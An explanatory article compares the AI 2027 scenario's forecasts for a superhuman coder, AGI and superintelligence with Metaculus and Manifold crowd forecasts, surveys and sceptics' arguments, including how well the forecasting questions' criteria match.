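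The August update also reduced the role of time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs. The forecasters now preferred to measure coding uplift, or how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made them twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to engineers working 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. From this update on, the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

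In November the forecasters moved their dates much closer. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's speed-up of research five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate covers only one company and is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and three times the historical rate. But in August this speed-up had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario, and the plot of *AI 2027* depends on it more than on any other measure.

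The November update reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates of the group, and he gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

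## Whether the crowd and the AI 2027 authors disagreed

In the spring of 2025, the Metaculus crowd and *AI 2027*'s forecasters had median dates within about three years of each other, though for different events. They disagreed more about what would follow. The crowd expected the step from early AGI to superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) to take years, while in the scenario it takes months.

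Harms argued in April 2025 that the forecasts were similar, judging that the crowd's midpoint of 2031 roughly matched FutureSearch's forecast and that Lifland's was earlier, but not radically so. Harms also thought that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and probably Sam Altman of OpenAI had similar timelines. If Harms is right, someone who trusts the Metaculus date has little reason to dismiss the scenario as eccentric.

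Schwarz, whose team had the latest dates of the three, called this comparison "broadly correct" and described FutureSearch's published forecast as fairly close to those of similar crowds. But Schwarz, like Harms, warned that a superhuman coder is not an AGI, which makes the crowd's date hard to interpret. Other critics went further and argued that the Metaculus questions have so little to do with AGI that nobody should use them as evidence of when it will arrive.

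### A story set in 2027 and a median of 2031

The four-year gap between AI 2027 and the crowd's median does not by itself show a disagreement. AI 2027 is set near the most likely date for AGI, not the median, and the crowd's probability curve peaked at about the same time. The crowd also gave AGI about a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of 2027, assuming its probability was spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median of its February 2025 forecast on the strong AGI question.

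Adding a few wars or scandals to the AI 2027 scenario would have made it more realistic in one way but less so in another. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, discusses how including such surprises gives critics more to attack, because any particular one is very unlikely to happen.

Harms compared the crowd's forecast with the main chart in *Timelines Forecast*, but that chart shows the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which leaves out wars, government intervention and trouble inside the companies. Metaculus users have to allow for all of these, so the all-things-considered forecasts are a better match for the crowd's. In those forecasts, Lifland's median is in 2030, about a year before the crowd's, and FutureSearch's is in November 2033, at least two years after it. Lifland is therefore closer to the crowd than FutureSearch is, the reverse of what Harms saw in the chart.

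### Whether the superhuman coder comes first

The gap between FutureSearch and the crowd could be larger still. If a superhuman coder always arrives before AGI, as it does in the scenario, a forecaster's median date for AGI cannot be earlier than their median date for the superhuman coder. FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder was November 2033, so its median for AGI would have to be then or later, while the crowd's was about 2031. FutureSearch would then be more cautious than the crowd, even though both dates fall in the early 2030s.

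Lifland's forecasts match the crowd's more closely under the same assumption. Epoch AI reports that his median for AGI was around 2031 when he was debating timelines with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Harms's chart shows the same year for the crowd, although Lifland was not forecasting an AI that could assemble a model car.

But the assumption may be wrong for the Metaculus questions. The strong question's coding test is much easier than the superhuman coder milestone and has no speed or cost requirement. If an AI can pass the four tests years before anyone builds a superhuman coder, the crowd's 2031 and FutureSearch's 2033 are compatible. The main reason to doubt this order is the model car test, since an AI could take over all the coding at a company without being able to control a robot hand.

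### What the Metaculus tests leave out

The model car requirement is the most obvious reason the strong question could resolve too late. An AI that does all office work but cannot assemble a model Ferrari would change the economy without meeting the criteria.

The Turing tests could also cause a delay. A judge could identify most chatbots by asking how to make chemical weapons, because developers have trained them to refuse, often with a lecture. A developer would have to build a system that passes for a person, and may have no commercial reason to do so. The weak question also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Leading models were probably trained on more, and their developers seldom disclose the training data.

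In 2024, when the two medians were about 2027 and 2032, one critic of the questions thought these hurdles made such early dates unreasonable. The reply was that the tests are also easy in an important way, because all the tasks are short. An AI could pass them all and still not be able to replace most office workers, who have to keep a project going for weeks. The tests also don't check whether an AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person. So someone who thinks the automation of office work is decades away could still expect both questions to resolve within a few years.

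Both sides of that exchange assumed that Metaculus users forecast the written criteria, but users may have been forecasting their own idea of AGI instead. In early 2025 the median for the strong question was three and a half years later than for the weak question, so users treated the two differently. They may have been thinking of the robotics test or reacting only to the word "weakly" in the weak question's title.

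The same dispute came up in the spring of 2025, when a group that had cited the strong question as evidence for AGI by 2030 agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy. The group itself used Google DeepMind's definition of "competent AGI", an AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It had included the Metaculus figure mainly to show how much timelines had shortened over the previous few years, and it knew of no better public forecast.

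That is a reasonable defence of using the question to follow changes in opinion, since the criteria have stayed nearly the same. It does little to support the comparison with *AI 2027*, which depends on the date itself. The mismatch could shift the date by several years in either direction, more than the one-year gap between Lifland and the crowd. The crowd's median is therefore too imprecise to show that the two agreed closely, though it is evidence against their being decades apart.

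### Questions about the scenario's own claims

On 12 June 2025, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions about the scenario, covering AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The AI Futures team gave input on the questions, and Metaculus invited users to suggest more. In July 2026 Metaculus listed 16 questions in the series.

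Three questions that opened the day before the announcement fit these themes, but none is about when a superhuman coder will arrive. The closest is Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), which is about a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, the first step of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. In August 2025 its median was 31 March 2027, with quartiles of September 2026 and October 2027. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, when the crowd expected AI only to match the best human on a handful of well-defined research tasks.

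The crowd also expected this step later than some of the forecasters did. Its median was four months after the end of Jurkovic's 80% interval, but well inside the wider interval that Lifland and FutureSearch shared. Adding each forecaster's estimate of the remaining gaps to the crowd's date gives a superhuman coder at the end of 2029 for Jurkovic, in October 2030 for Lifland and in mid-2033 for FutureSearch. These sums ignore any speed-up from AI helping with research, and the crowd's date comes from only 13 people.

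The other two questions drew more forecasters. In the autumn of 2025, 82 people answering Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 20%. In Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025), 85 people estimated that the organisation with the most computing capacity would hold 25.4% of the total at the start of 2028. That estimate is relevant to the scenario's choice to follow a single leading company with rivals months behind. Harms objected to that choice because the leading American companies were close together and researchers would spread each company's ideas by changing jobs or talking at parties.

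Two forecasts outside the series more closely address when coding will be automated. One is from Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* and concerns when AIs will "program programs that can program AIs". In August 2025, it had 627 forecasters and an estimate of 24 April 2028. That is near Jurkovic's date for the superhuman coder, but the question's title does not mention speed or cost, which make up much of the superhuman coder's definition.

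The other forecast was more favourable to the scenario than the authors were. On 1 July 2025, traders in Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) gave AI a 32% chance of doing so in coding by January 2027. The market's creator set a high bar by requiring that AI be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems, with an exception for AI research. Lifland's corrected time-horizon model gives a superhuman coder about a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 11 months after the market's deadline. But the market had only 35 traders using play money, and one of them bet on "no", reasoning that a "yes" would mean everyone was doomed anyway.

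### From the superhuman coder to superintelligence

In the scenario, AI that exceeds people at every task arrives about nine months after the superhuman coder. By December 2027, according to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, the company's best model can make AI research 1,000 times as fast.

The crowd expected a slower transition from weak AGI to superintelligence than AI 2027 describes. In July 2025, the 320 forecasters on Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) gave a median of 30 months until the first superintelligent AI. The quartiles were about eight months and ten years, and the crowd gave a 12% chance that it would take more than 50 years. A similar question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), is about a superintelligent "oracle" and had a median of 19 months in February, before the scenario came out.

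These figures overstate the disagreement if weak AGI comes before the superhuman coder, because the 30 months would then include the time between the two. The crowd also put the chance of a gap of nine months or less at slightly more than a quarter, so it considered the scenario's pace fast but not outlandish. Harms thought forecasters in the markets were less convinced than the story suggests that superintelligence would follow immediately, but added that the authors were less convinced too.

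Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* is more directly about a jump from AGI to superintelligence within six months, but its prices are hard to use. In March 2025 they implied a 42% chance of such a jump before 2030 and a 76% chance of "after 2030 or never", although the two should add up to no more than 100%.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a clearer result from a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) considered what would follow if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Even if AI could beat researchers on month-long projects, both groups saw only about a 20% chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast, so that each year brought as much improvement as the three years up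 to GPT-5.

The *AI 2027* forecasters expected a larger speed-up in AI progress than the survey's participants did, and from a less capable system. Their estimates of the speed-up from a superhuman coder apply only to algorithms, which they credited with half of AI progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress becomes (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast for Lifland and (5.5 + 1) / 2 = 3.25 times as fast for Jurkovic. Both central estimates are above a threshold that the participants thought AI would probably not reach. The participants also considered RE-Bench results uninformative, while Lifland's preferred model starts from them.

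### The sceptical case, and whether 2025 could settle it

One sceptic predicted in April 2025 that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The sceptic described those who expect AGI soon as an insular group whose members encourage each other to name ever shorter timelines, and said that most AI experts and superforecasters gave much later dates. If this is right, agreement between Metaculus and AI 2027 would be weak support for the scenario, because many Metaculus users probably follow the same discussions as its authors.

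The rest of the case was about what AI could do. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve, even the best reasoning models scored below 5%. Chatbots made basic errors, such as having a later event cause an earlier one. They also had little visible effect on productivity. In customer support, for example, AI assistance helped the least skilled workers but slightly lowered customer satisfaction with the best ones.

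Critics of this argument replied that the puzzles' designers had picked tasks that current models fail, and that models had nearly solved the first version of the test. Scores on such tests often stay near zero and then climb quickly. OpenAI's models had gone from 0.8% to 4% on the new version in about a year, although both sides recognized that it was risky to draw a trend from so few points.

The sceptic's prediction was closer to the other forecasts than it sounds. In February 2025 the crowd gave about a 50% chance that nobody would have built AGI, as the strong question defines it, by the start of 2030, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was also 2030. The forecasters differed in how sure they were, and on whether AGI would at least be close by then. AI 2027 invites readers who disagree with a forecast to propose a bet, and offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

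Results from 2025 did little to show which camp was right. Around the start of that year, 421 people forecast AI progress in an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI later reviewed with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmarks related to AI research, the early group had a mean score of −0.014 and the later group 0.059, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 39% of the time.

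The survey did not test the sceptic's view, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040. People with long timelines can also still expect fast progress on benchmarks. Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about how much a high score shows about an AI's ability to do real work. The median respondent predicted a RE-Bench score of 1.1 by the end of 2025, very close to the actual 1.13. But respondents underestimated revenue, which is a more direct sign of whether customers find AI useful. The median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.
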